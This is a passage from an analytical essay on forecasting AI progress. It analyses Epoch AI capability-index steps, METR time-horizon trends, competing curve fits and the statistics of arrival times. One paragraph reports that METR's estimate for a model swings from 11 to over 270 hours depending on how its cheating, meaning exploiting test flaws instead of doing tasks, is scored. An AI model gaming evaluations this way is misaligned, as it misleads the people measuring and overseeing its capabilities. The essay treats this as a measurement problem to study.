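| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | – |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | +6.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | +6.1 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.9 | +2.2 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 148.0 | +3.1 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | +2.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | +4.7 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | +3.2 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | +3.4 |

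The steps, statistics and hindcast below are calculated from these published scores. The average step is 3.9 points, with a standard deviation of 1.7. If the steps are independent, this implies a drift of about 16 points a year and yearly shocks of about 3.4 points, roughly a fifth of the drift. By this measure, AI progress has been steadier than progress in transistors, one of the steadiest technologies in Farmer and Lafond's set, where the shocks were about half the drift.

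The comparison isn't entirely fair, because costs can rise but a frontier can't fall, which makes the frontier's steps look more regular. Two years is also a short and favourable period. Over the 13 quarters from March 2023, the ratio of shocks to drift is about 0.4, much closer to the ratio for transistors.

### What happened after late 2024

The two largest steps came in a row, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1. These were its first reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Gains then slowed to 2.2, 3.1 and 2.0 points in the next three quarters.

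A slowdown like this could mean that the frontier was falling back towards its old trend, or only that its gains had returned to their normal pace. A small hindcast helps to compare these explanations. Suppose two forecasters in December 2024 had the scores since March 2023. The first treats the jump as permanent and adds the average past step of 2.4 points to the latest score every quarter. The second fits a straight line to all the quarterly scores and expects the frontier to return to it.

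| Quarter ending | Actual | Forecast if the jump lasts | Forecast if it fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 144.9 | 145.2 | 139.9 |
| June 2025 | 148.0 | 147.6 | 142.1 |
| September 2025 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 144.3 |
| December 2025 | 154.7 | 152.4 | 146.5 |
| March 2026 | 157.9 | 154.8 | 148.7 |
| June 2026 | 161.3 | 157.2 | 150.9 |

The first forecaster is almost exactly right for three quarters and then somewhat too low. The second is about five points too low at the start and ten points too low by the end. So the frontier slowed after the jump but never returned to its old trend line.

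A lasting effect is plausible because developers kept using the new method. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-pro and GPT-5, which took the lead after o1, were also reasoning models, so they benefited from the kind of training that had made o1 better. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025 without this training, scored 137.6, about five points below o1.

But the hindcast is only one episode, and it has two weaknesses. First, a random walk with this history is hard to contradict. The seven steps up to December 2024 had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, which in Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical error of about 12 points for a forecast six quarters ahead. Even if the frontier had landed on the second forecaster's line, that would not have been much evidence against the first forecaster.

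Second, a lasting jump is hard to distinguish from a higher drift. The straight line from June 2024 to June 2026 rises by 3.9 points per quarter. The frontier was 4.9 points above that line in December 2024 but 0.4 points above it by September 2025, so nearly all of the jump faded within three quarters when measured against this steeper line. The same June 2026 score is consistent with a jump that lasted if the normal pace is about 3 points per quarter, and with one that faded if the pace is about 4.

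### Do large steps follow large steps?

The usual way to estimate the correlation between successive steps in a short series is to multiply each step's deviation from the average by the next step's, add up the products, and divide by the sum of all the squared deviations. For the eight steps in the table, this gives 0.16. The standard error is about $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.35, so this is no evidence of momentum or reversion.

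The result also depends heavily on the starting date:

| Series starts | Number of steps | Average step | Correlation of successive steps | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 13 | 2.7 | +0.54 | 0.28 |
| June 2024 | 8 | 3.9 | +0.16 | 0.35 |
| September 2024 | 7 | 3.5 | −0.35 | 0.38 |

The series seems to show strong momentum if it starts in March 2023. No model in the table overtook GPT-4 in 2023, so this longer series begins with three steps of zero and one of about 1 point, and nearly all the later steps are larger. Compared with a single average of 2.7, the early steps are all below it and most of the later ones are above it, so small steps appear to follow small ones and large steps to follow large ones.

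A change in drift alone can produce this pattern. With separate averages before and after the end of March 2024, the correlation falls from 0.54 to 0.03. Epoch AI has separately reported an acceleration at about that time. Choosing the break after seeing the data exaggerates the drop, but the result still shows that apparent momentum can arise without one large step causing another.

If the sample starts in September 2024, it leaves out only the first of the two large steps, and the correlation changes sign. The positive correlation in the middle row therefore depends on a single pair of quarters. Both steps may also come from the same advance. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in stages, and if it had released o1 in September, the frontier would have made one step of 12.7 points followed by one of zero. A single advance spread over two quarters looks like momentum, as does a shock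 that carries over into the following year in Farmer and Lafond's model. Someone who recognised the advance in September 2024 could have expected a second gain, but would have learned nothing about the next new method.

### Errors in the index

Measurement error, by contrast, lowers the measured correlation, as it did with Vance's tasks. If each of Epoch AI's quarterly scores had an independent error of 0.5 points, the real correlation behind the measured 0.16 would be about 0.3. With errors of 0.7 points, it would be about 0.5.

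Errors of that size are quite possible. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.4 to 170.3. That interval overstates the uncertainty in a single step, because some of the error affects neighbouring models in the same way. A test of momentum depends on the uncertainty in the difference between two models. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version of the index that allows such direct comparisons.

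Revisions also show that the scores aren't exact. GPT-5.2 Pro had between 152 and 153 points in an earlier Epoch AI table and has 154.7 in the one used here. That change is larger than some of the quarterly steps, although a revision that moves all recent models together would leave the steps almost unchanged.

The leading model can change as well. ProPakistani, a news site, reported a ranking in which Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, but in the table used for the calculations GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new lead, even if it is well within the margin of error. Such small differences affect the quarterly values less than they affect a count of new leaders, because two nearly tied models give nearly the same frontier.

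### What a record-only series hides

A frontier series includes only models that set a record, so it omits declines between versions of the same model. In Epoch AI's table, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 121.7, four points below the March version. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 144.9 in its March 2025 version to 142.6 in the May version, then rose to 146.2 in the June version. Measurement error may explain one or both declines.

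This weakens any test of whether jumps last, because a reversal shows up only as a pause. GPT-4's long lead may be an example. The index doesn't score models released before 2023, so we can't measure how far GPT-4 was above the earlier trend, but a series that begins with its release probably begins near the top of a jump. The quarters afterwards may have been flat because other developers were catching up.

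There was much less room for a hidden reversal after o1, because another model overtook it 98 days later and the frontier had gained a further 18.6 points by June 2026. A lucky score can delay the next record but can't raise the scores of later models.

Following one developer's successive models makes falls visible. Here are Anthropic's main models in order of release, with ECI scores from the same table:

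| Model | ECI | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 119.4 | – |
| Claude 2.1 | 117.9 | −1.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 126.9 | +9.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | +3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.3 | +4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | +7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.1 | +1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 144.3 | +1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | +2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.6 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | +5.9 |
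| Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.3 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.3 | +2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | +2.7 |

Only one of the 13 steps is a fall, so the upward drift doesn't come from counting only record-setting models. The large steps mostly lasted too. The models that followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 improved more slowly but didn't lose the earlier gains.

The correlation between successive steps is −0.30, with a standard error of 0.28, which is weak evidence of reversion. Nearly all of that correlation comes from Claude 2.1, for which Epoch AI's interval runs from 109 to 121, and without that model it is −0.04. Choosing the models also involves some judgement, since Anthropic sells several sizes at once, and the time between releases varied from 12 days to more than four months.

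### How much data would settle it?

Eight quarterly steps can't distinguish between very different processes. With a standard error of 0.35, the usual 95% range around 0.16 runs from about −0.5 to 0.9. Here is how many steps it would take to tell each possible correlation from zero by two standard errors:

| Process | Correlation of neighbouring steps | Steps needed | Time at one step per quarter |
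|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks vanish after one quarter | −0.50 | 16 | 4 years |
| Independent, lasting shocks | 0 | – | – |
| Momentum as measured directly in technology costs | +0.24 | about 70 | about 18 years |
| Momentum that matches the cost forecast errors | +0.45 | about 20 | 5 years |

The measured value is compatible with every row, though only barely with the first. The estimate is also biased slightly downward. With eight independent steps, it would average about −0.13 instead of zero, because the average step is estimated from the same data. Monthly values wouldn't help much, because a new leader stays ahead for about seven weeks. Many monthly steps would therefore be zero, and the rest would depend on release dates.

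Later scores do not change the result much. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model, released in September 2026, a score of 166. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted.

Some of that last gain may come from re-estimating the index. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 points in Lee's comparison but 166 in October, so the step to Claude Fable 5.2 could be 8 points or closer to 6. The October score is from Mantell and Stewart (2026), who reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1. With the steps to Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra added, the series has a correlation of about 0.2 in either case, with a standard error of 0.32. If the recent jump is like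 the one in late 2024, the next few quarters will bring smaller gains on top of the new level. If the frontier stalls until the old trend catches up, it will be the first clear case of reversion since GPT-4.

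## Is the trend itself stable?

In a random walk with drift, a forecaster can't predict single steps but can estimate the drift by averaging past ones. This estimate is only useful for forecasting if the drift stays roughly the same. The ECI's quarterly steps have averaged 2.7 points since March 2023 but 3.9 since June 2024, so the drift may have risen permanently, risen temporarily, or still be rising.

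### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well eight curves predict later scores on four measures. The measures are the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models have five attempts to submit working code. These are the curves, with $t$ in years:

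| Curve | Formula | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a+bt$ | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, one for the rest | can jump and change slope once |
| Piecewise linear | one line, or two with a break chosen from the data | changes at most once |
| Log-augmented | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | rises by the same amount every year |
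| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$ with $p>1$ | rises at a pace that depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | becomes infinite at a fixed date |

A curve with more parameters nearly always fits old data better, so the researchers compared the curves by hindcasting, moving the starting date forward one observation at a time. They decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, one of which used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whether or not they set a record. The broad conclusions were the same for all four.

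On three of the measures, the straight line did clearly worse than curves that allow acceleration. The best curve across those three was the reasoning split, in which reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the study can't establish a precise growth rate.

The three results support each other less than they seem to, because the ECI and the mathematics index share some benchmarks, including FrontierMath. The reasoning split also relies on hindsight that no forecaster had in early 2024. Nobody can fit a line to reasoning models until at least two exist, so the split could describe the new drift soon after the change but couldn't have predicted the change.

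The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on problems that allow so few attempts and no outside tools, but also notes that the data cover only about a year before reasoning models. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Both subjects are therefore well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training rewards its successes. The drift may have risen much less on tasks that are hard to check.

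### METR's doubling times

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the time horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time depends heavily on the starting year:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
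|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The new series keeps the old estimates for models from before 2023. If the drift is constant, the rows should differ only by noise. But METR's 95% interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days, which excludes the long-run figure of 196. A chart by Poleg, based on METR's results for 26 models up to April 2026, gives about 188 days for the whole period and 129 since 2023, almost the same as in January.

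Some of the difference between the rows comes from where the series happens to start. The following table uses METR's January estimates, and the pace is calculated from release dates:

| Model | Released | Horizon, minutes | Doublings since previous row | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 | 0.5 | about 800 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 3.6 | 80 |
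| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 1.8 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 0.6 | about 190 |

The horizon hardly grew for 14 months after GPT-4, then grew twelvefold in nine months. A trend that starts in 2024 is about as steep as it could be, because it begins at the end of this pause. As with the ECI, some of the later speed may have been catching up. The individual rows are also very uncertain. If GPT-4o's true horizon were 6 minutes instead of 5, its figure would fall from about 800 days to about 550.

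### A plateau fitted to the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data are just as compatible with progress that levels off. They took 15 frontier models from METR's original series, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-curve to the horizon $h$ in minutes:

$$h = \frac{\gamma}{1+e^{-(\delta_1 d+\delta_2)}}.$$

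Here $d$ is the release date and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where it has reached half the ceiling. METR had earlier fitted such a curve and found an inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, a date that had already passed.

Their result depends on measuring errors in minutes. Suppose a curve predicts half the true horizon for both GPT-4 (5.4 minutes on the old tasks) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes). Each prediction is off by one doubling, but in squared minutes the second error counts about a thousand times as much as the first. The S-curve therefore mostly describes the last few models, whose horizons rose by roughly similar numbers of minutes.

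The simple S-curve also implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes, twice the roughly 100-minute horizons of models released around June 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes on the same tasks, though with an interval from 110 to 1,268. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 719 minutes on the newer tasks. These results probably contradicted the S-curve within months of its publication.

Ge and colleagues also propose a more plausible model, in which reasoning multiplies the ability of the underlying language model:

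$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\, r(d)\big).$$

Both $b$ (base ability) and $r$ (reasoning) follow S-curves, and $r$ is zero for models without reasoning. The estimated inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecasts nearly match METR's exponential until July 2026, then level off. A plateau in time horizons should also appear in the ECI, which rises roughly with their logarithm. The highest ECI score rose from 161.3 in June 2026 to 166 with GPT-6 Astra in September, so the ECI showed no sign of a plateau in the first quarter after the forecasts diverge.

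The researchers acknowledge that they tested every fit on the data used to make it, that their model has more parameters than METR's, and that differences in fitting methods make the comparison unfair. A version of their model with exponentials in place of S-curves has a mean squared error of 2,875, compared with 340 for METR's curve, even though METR's curve is a special case of that version with the reasoning term set to zero. A more flexible formula can't fit worse by the same criterion, so the gap must come from how the researchers estimated the parameters. The lower error of their S-curve version, 204, is therefore not good evidence for a plateau.

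Their explanation is more useful than their fitted curve. The growth rate of an S-curve, measured in doublings per year, only falls, and the same is true of a product of S-curves. Steady exponential growth therefore requires developers to keep finding new methods as the old ones level off. The drift then depends on how often breakthroughs arrive, and a forecaster can't predict from a fitted curve when the next one will come.

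### One bend or continuing acceleration?

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves for the logarithm of the horizon to METR's newer data: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve. The model let tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. The curves fitted about equally well but gave different forecasts. On average, the straight line reached a horizon of one month in September 2028 and the quadratic in November 2027, while the S-curve almost never reached it. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, and the data had practically no influence on the estimated date.

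This result is compatible with Epoch AI's finding that a straight line does badly if the drift rose once, around 2024, and has been roughly constant since. Moss's main analysis used only METR's newer series, and including more of the early models produced a visible kink. A METR researcher replied that some of the curves would probably not fit the trend back to 2019 well. There is good evidence that the drift rose once, but not that it keeps rising.

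Hilton, a researcher at the AI safety organisation ARC, argues on similar grounds in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that it's unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on faster-than-exponential curves fitted to these measurements. He thinks the recent speed should be temporary because developers had only just begun to apply reinforcement learning to reasoning on a large scale, so they could increase the computing for it very quickly from a low base.

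An invented example shows why this can't continue. Suppose reinforcement learning starts with 1% as much computing as the rest of training, and grows thirtyfold a year while the rest grows threefold. The ratio rises tenfold a year, so the two are equal after two years. Another thirtyfold increase would then multiply the whole training budget by about 16. Unless developers can afford that, reinforcement learning has to slow to roughly the rate at which the budget grows. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and similarly forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

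Hilton also gives a theoretical argument for a steady exponential. A model that practises on tasks twice as long gets feedback half as often, so training it should take about twice as much compute. If compute grows exponentially, so should the horizon. He recommends forecasting with an exponential trend fitted to as many past years as the forecast looks ahead. A one-year forecast would then use the recent pace, while a five-year forecast would use the slower average pace of the past five years.

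Someone who worked on the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, replied that the two hypotheses are hard to tell apart from the data. They expect acceleration for conceptual reasons. Going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks requires new skills in planning and correcting errors, but someone who can work productively for a million years should need almost nothing new to work for ten million. Hilton doubts that such general skills exist, since a larger project also has more complicated parts to combine. He adds that even a system that completes 99% of million-year tasks would finish ten in a row only about 90% of the time.

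Hilton later became less certain because of progress in mathematics. He quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who saw AI go from solving problems that take an expert about five seconds to ones that take one minute, ten minutes and 100 minutes in successive years. Brown extended that tenfold growth and expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of very hard open problems, perhaps in 2028. He says it happened much sooner. If careful measurement confirmed this speedup, it would be evidence of faster-than-exponential growth. But announced solutions are a biased sample because nobody announces the problems AI failed to solve, so Hilton asks for a study that counts attempts as well as successes.

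### When the measuring instrument changes

Changing the tests can also bend the measured trend. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the AI systems were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the old and new estimates for seven models and found that one doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Most of this stretch comes from two versions of GPT-4, whose estimates fell by 35% and 57%. Among the other five models in METR's table, the ratio is close to 1. So the revision mostly lowered the starting point, which makes later growth look faster. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about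 31 models with both old and new estimates.

Choices in the analysis matter too, especially for the best models, because few tasks are hard enough for them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a mistake in the fitting method that had raised recent estimates by up to a quarter. It then tests how much other choices would change the result for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column converts each change into time, at one doubling per 131 days:

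| Choice | Horizon at 50% success | Change in doublings | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 12.0 hours | – | – |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours | −0.4 | 54 days |
| Use only private tasks | 7.2 hours | −0.7 | 97 days |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | −0.2 | 20–31 days |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | perhaps 30% lower | −0.5 | 67 days |

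In the second row, better performance produces a shorter horizon, which looks wrong but follows from METR's method. The method fits an S-curve to success rates at different task lengths, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve and push that point towards longer tasks, so removing them makes the curve steeper and the horizon shorter.

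All of these changes lower the estimate. If older models are less affected, as METR generally finds, the recent trend is probably somewhat too steep. An error of half a doubling could easily explain an apparent acceleration over the last one or two models, but it can't explain most of the growth since GPT-4, because the horizon has doubled more than seven times since then. METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices, often a factor of two in either direction. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that only 14 tasks in the original set took people between one and four hours, the range that determined the estimates for frontier models in 2025.

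Cheating can matter far more than any of this. A model cheats when it passes a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating is scored. The lowest and highest figures are more than 4.6 doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress at the pace since 2023. The two higher figures also extrapolate well beyond METR's tasks, none of which takes a person longer than about 30 hours. Adding this model to a trend could show a stall or a huge acceleration, depending on which figure is used.

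Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined a different problem with METR's scale, its assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. When they let the data determine this relationship, their model predicted held-out results better on all 12 of their accuracy measures. They found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

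The 2024 bend probably isn't an artefact, even though the growth from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed through this whole range. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.996), so the bend appears in ability too. METR's assumption of a straight relationship seems to make its figures track ability more closely than time. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

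However, 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative results in Costa's sample of 62 AI systems came from METR's time-horizon programme, so most of the results share the same tasks and any errors in those tasks. There is also too little data in the sample to attribute the bend to growth in training compute. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon, because developers of closed models usually don't publish their compute, and none of the open models in the sample had a METR horizon.

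### Drift that switches or wanders

Suppose progress switches between a slow regime, in which ECI rises by an average of 2 points per quarter, and a fast one, in which it rises by 4. Quarterly gains vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, as in the quarterly ECI series since June 2024. A forecaster who considers both regimes equally likely expects a gain of 3 points. If the gain is 5, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the fast regime to 80%. Assuming the regime doesn't change, the forecaster then expects a gain of 3.6 in the next quarter. After a gain of only 2, the forecaster would instead expect about 2.7.

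Large steps therefore tend to follow large steps, which resembles the apparent momentum in the ECI series from March 2023. The process is still a submartingale, but a forecaster can't know the drift exactly, and each new score gives little evidence about it. A forecaster who estimates the drift by averaging a long history mixes the regimes, and one who averages only the last few steps mostly measures noise.

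Instead of switching between two values, drift might wander, changing by a small random amount every quarter. If the typical change is $w$ and the typical shock is $s$, the variance of the forecast error after $h$ quarters is

$$hs^2 + w^2\,\frac{h(h+1)(2h+1)}{6}.$$

This assumes that the forecaster knows today's drift exactly. The second term grows with the cube of the horizon, because a change in drift affects every later step. With $s = 1.7$ and an assumed $w$ of 0.5, a drift of 4 points per quarter gives the following results:

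| Quarters ahead | Expected gain | Typical error from shocks | Typical error from wandering drift | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 48 | 5.9 | 12.7 | 14.0 |
| 20 | 80 | 7.6 | 26.8 | 27.8 |

The wandering adds about 1 point to the typical error of a one-year forecast and causes nearly all of the error over five years. A drift that wanders without limit also eventually becomes negative in some possible futures, so the process is not strictly a submartingale. This model may overstate how much the drift wanders, since the drift of AI progress depends on budgets and research staff that don't usually change at random every quarter. Two or three years of fast growth are too little data to estimate $w$.

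### Research that speeds up research

If AI helps researchers to build better AI, each gain makes later gains larger. In a simple version, the expected step is

$$E[X_{n+1}-X_n\mid F_n] = d + b\,(X_n-X_0),$$

where $b$ measures how much each point of capability adds to later progress. A shock of 9 points is then multiplied by $1+b$ at every step. With $b = 0.02$ it becomes 13.4 points after 20 steps, so feedback of this kind produces momentum.

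It would also be hard to detect at first. Here are the expected gains with a starting drift of 4 points per quarter:

| Quarters | Constant drift | With feedback | Difference | Typical sum of shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16.5 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 32 | 34.3 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 80 | 97.2 | 17.2 | 7.6 |

The difference is only about half the size of ordinary shocks after two years, but more than twice their size after five. A straight line through the first two years would therefore fit well but give a poor five-year forecast. This is why Hilton can reject faster-than-exponential fits to current data and still consider faster-than-exponential growth fairly likely later, once AI contributes substantially to AI research.

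In arguing against those fits, he thought the effect was far too small to explain the recent trend, partly because an earlier METR study had found little or no gain in programmers' productivity. AI systems have improved a lot since then, so that evidence is becoming outdated. The WeirdML result gives his view some independent support. General research feedback should speed up progress on most benchmarks, including those that developers don't target, whereas reinforcement learning should mainly help on tasks with checkable answers. The observed pattern fits reinforcement learning better, though WeirdML is only one benchmark with a short history.

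Estimating $b$ directly would require different data, such as how much research time AI saves and how much faster experiments produce useful results. Developers can collect such data long before feedback becomes visible in benchmark scores. But saving a lot of programming time might speed up overall progress only slightly if researchers still have to wait for computing power to run experiments.

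## What follows for forecast dates?

Forecasters usually want to know when AI will reach some level of capability, so uncertainty about scores becomes uncertainty about a date. Good and bad surprises partly cancel over a few years, so jumps add less to this uncertainty than one might expect. A wrong estimate of the drift or a badly chosen threshold can move the forecast date by years.

### The arrival time of a random walk

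The arrival time $T$ is the time until a process first reaches a threshold. Suppose a capability index $X_t$ starts at zero today and follows a random walk with a drift of $\mu$ points a year and yearly shocks with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points. The threshold is $d$ points away. (Here $d$ is a distance, not the drift.)

Subtracting the drift leaves a martingale, $X_t-\mu t$, which starts at zero. Its expected value is still zero at the moment of arrival, when $X_T=d$, so

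$$E[d-\mu T]=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad E[T]=\frac{d}{\mu}.$$

The square of this martingale grows by $\sigma^2$ a year on average, so subtracting $\sigma^2 t$ from the square gives another martingale. At arrival,

$$E[(d-\mu T)^2]=\sigma^2E[T] \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{standard deviation of } T=\frac{\sigma\sqrt{d}}{\mu^{1.5}}.$$

In the second formula, shocks add up to about $\sigma\sqrt{d/\mu}$ points over the $d/\mu$ years expected to cover the distance $d$, and dividing by the drift $\mu$ converts points into years. $T$ has an inverse Gaussian distribution, with a longer tail on the late side because slow progress leaves more time for further shocks.

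The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, put the ECI's growth at 15 points a year in August 2026. The quarterly steps since June 2024 imply yearly shocks of about 3.4 points. Take a hypothetical threshold 45 points above the current frontier, nearly twice the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The expected wait is $45/15$, or three years, with a standard deviation of

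$$\frac{3.4\times\sqrt{45}}{15^{1.5}}\approx 0.39 \text{ years},$$

or about five months. The 95% range runs from 2.3 to 3.8 years. The formula assumes that the index moves continuously, while real frontiers move when developers release models and usually overshoot the threshold a little. With one step per quarter, this delays arrival by about two months.

### Drift and threshold matter more than jumps

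The calculation so far treats the drift as known. With two years of data and yearly shocks of 3.4 points, the estimated drift has an error of $3.4/\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.4 points a year. When the drift is near 15 points a year, changing it by one point moves the arrival date by about 0.2 years, so this error alone makes the date uncertain by roughly six months. Combined with the shocks, it gives a typical error of seven or eight months.

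That still assumes a constant drift, but Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. If progress returned to the earlier pace, the frontier would rise about 8 ECI points a year and the wait would be nearly six years.

The drift could also rise. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that an internal index of the company's models rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterward. If the public frontier kept up the faster pace on the ECI, the wait would be about a year and a half.

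| Assumption | Years until arrival |
|---|---|
| Standard case: 45 points at 15 points a year | 3.0 |
| Shocks one standard deviation better or worse | 2.6 or 3.4 |
| Drift of 17.4 or 12.6 points a year | 2.6 or 3.6 |
| Threshold 30 or 60 points away | 2.0 or 4.0 |
| Drift of 8 points a year | 5.6 |
| Drift of 29 points a year | 1.6 |

The error in the drift is the main source of uncertainty for distant thresholds, as it is in Farmer and Lafond's long-range cost forecasts. For a threshold 180 points away, the shocks would add about nine months of uncertainty to a 12-year wait, and the 2.4-point error in the drift would add almost two years.

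Even on a single benchmark, the date when AI is forecast to reach a threshold can depend on the tools and prompts it is given. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast when AI would solve 90% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. They expected this around March 2026 with the best publicly known tools and prompts, but 22 months later, in January 2028, with their own simple setup.

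Most forecasts concern something broader than a benchmark score, so forecasters must also guess which score corresponds to it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median (the date by which he gives this a 50% chance of happening) from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

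A simple calculation shows how much each change matters. Suppose the present horizon is one hour and a working year has 2,000 hours:

| Horizon required | Wait at 5.5 months per doubling | Wait at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 working years | 69 months | 50 months |
| 1 working year | 60 months | 44 months |

Faster doubling saves 19 months and the lower requirement saves nine. A new model that unexpectedly doubled the horizon would save at most 5.5 months. (The group's full model gives earlier dates, partly because it allows growth to speed up.)

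Even the present level can be uncertain. By August, the AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the current uplift is 2, that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder requires an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the excess takes 21 months to grow from 1 to 19. If the current uplift is 4, as Anthropic's employees estimated in a survey, reaching 20 takes 13 months. If it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, reaching 20 takes 44 months. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than four months.

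### What one surprising model should change

Suppose the trend is 15 points a year and a new model scores 3 points above forecast. If the shock lasts, the forecast date for every threshold, however distant, moves 2.4 months earlier. If the shock fades, for example because the model was lucky with the test questions, distant dates shouldn't change.

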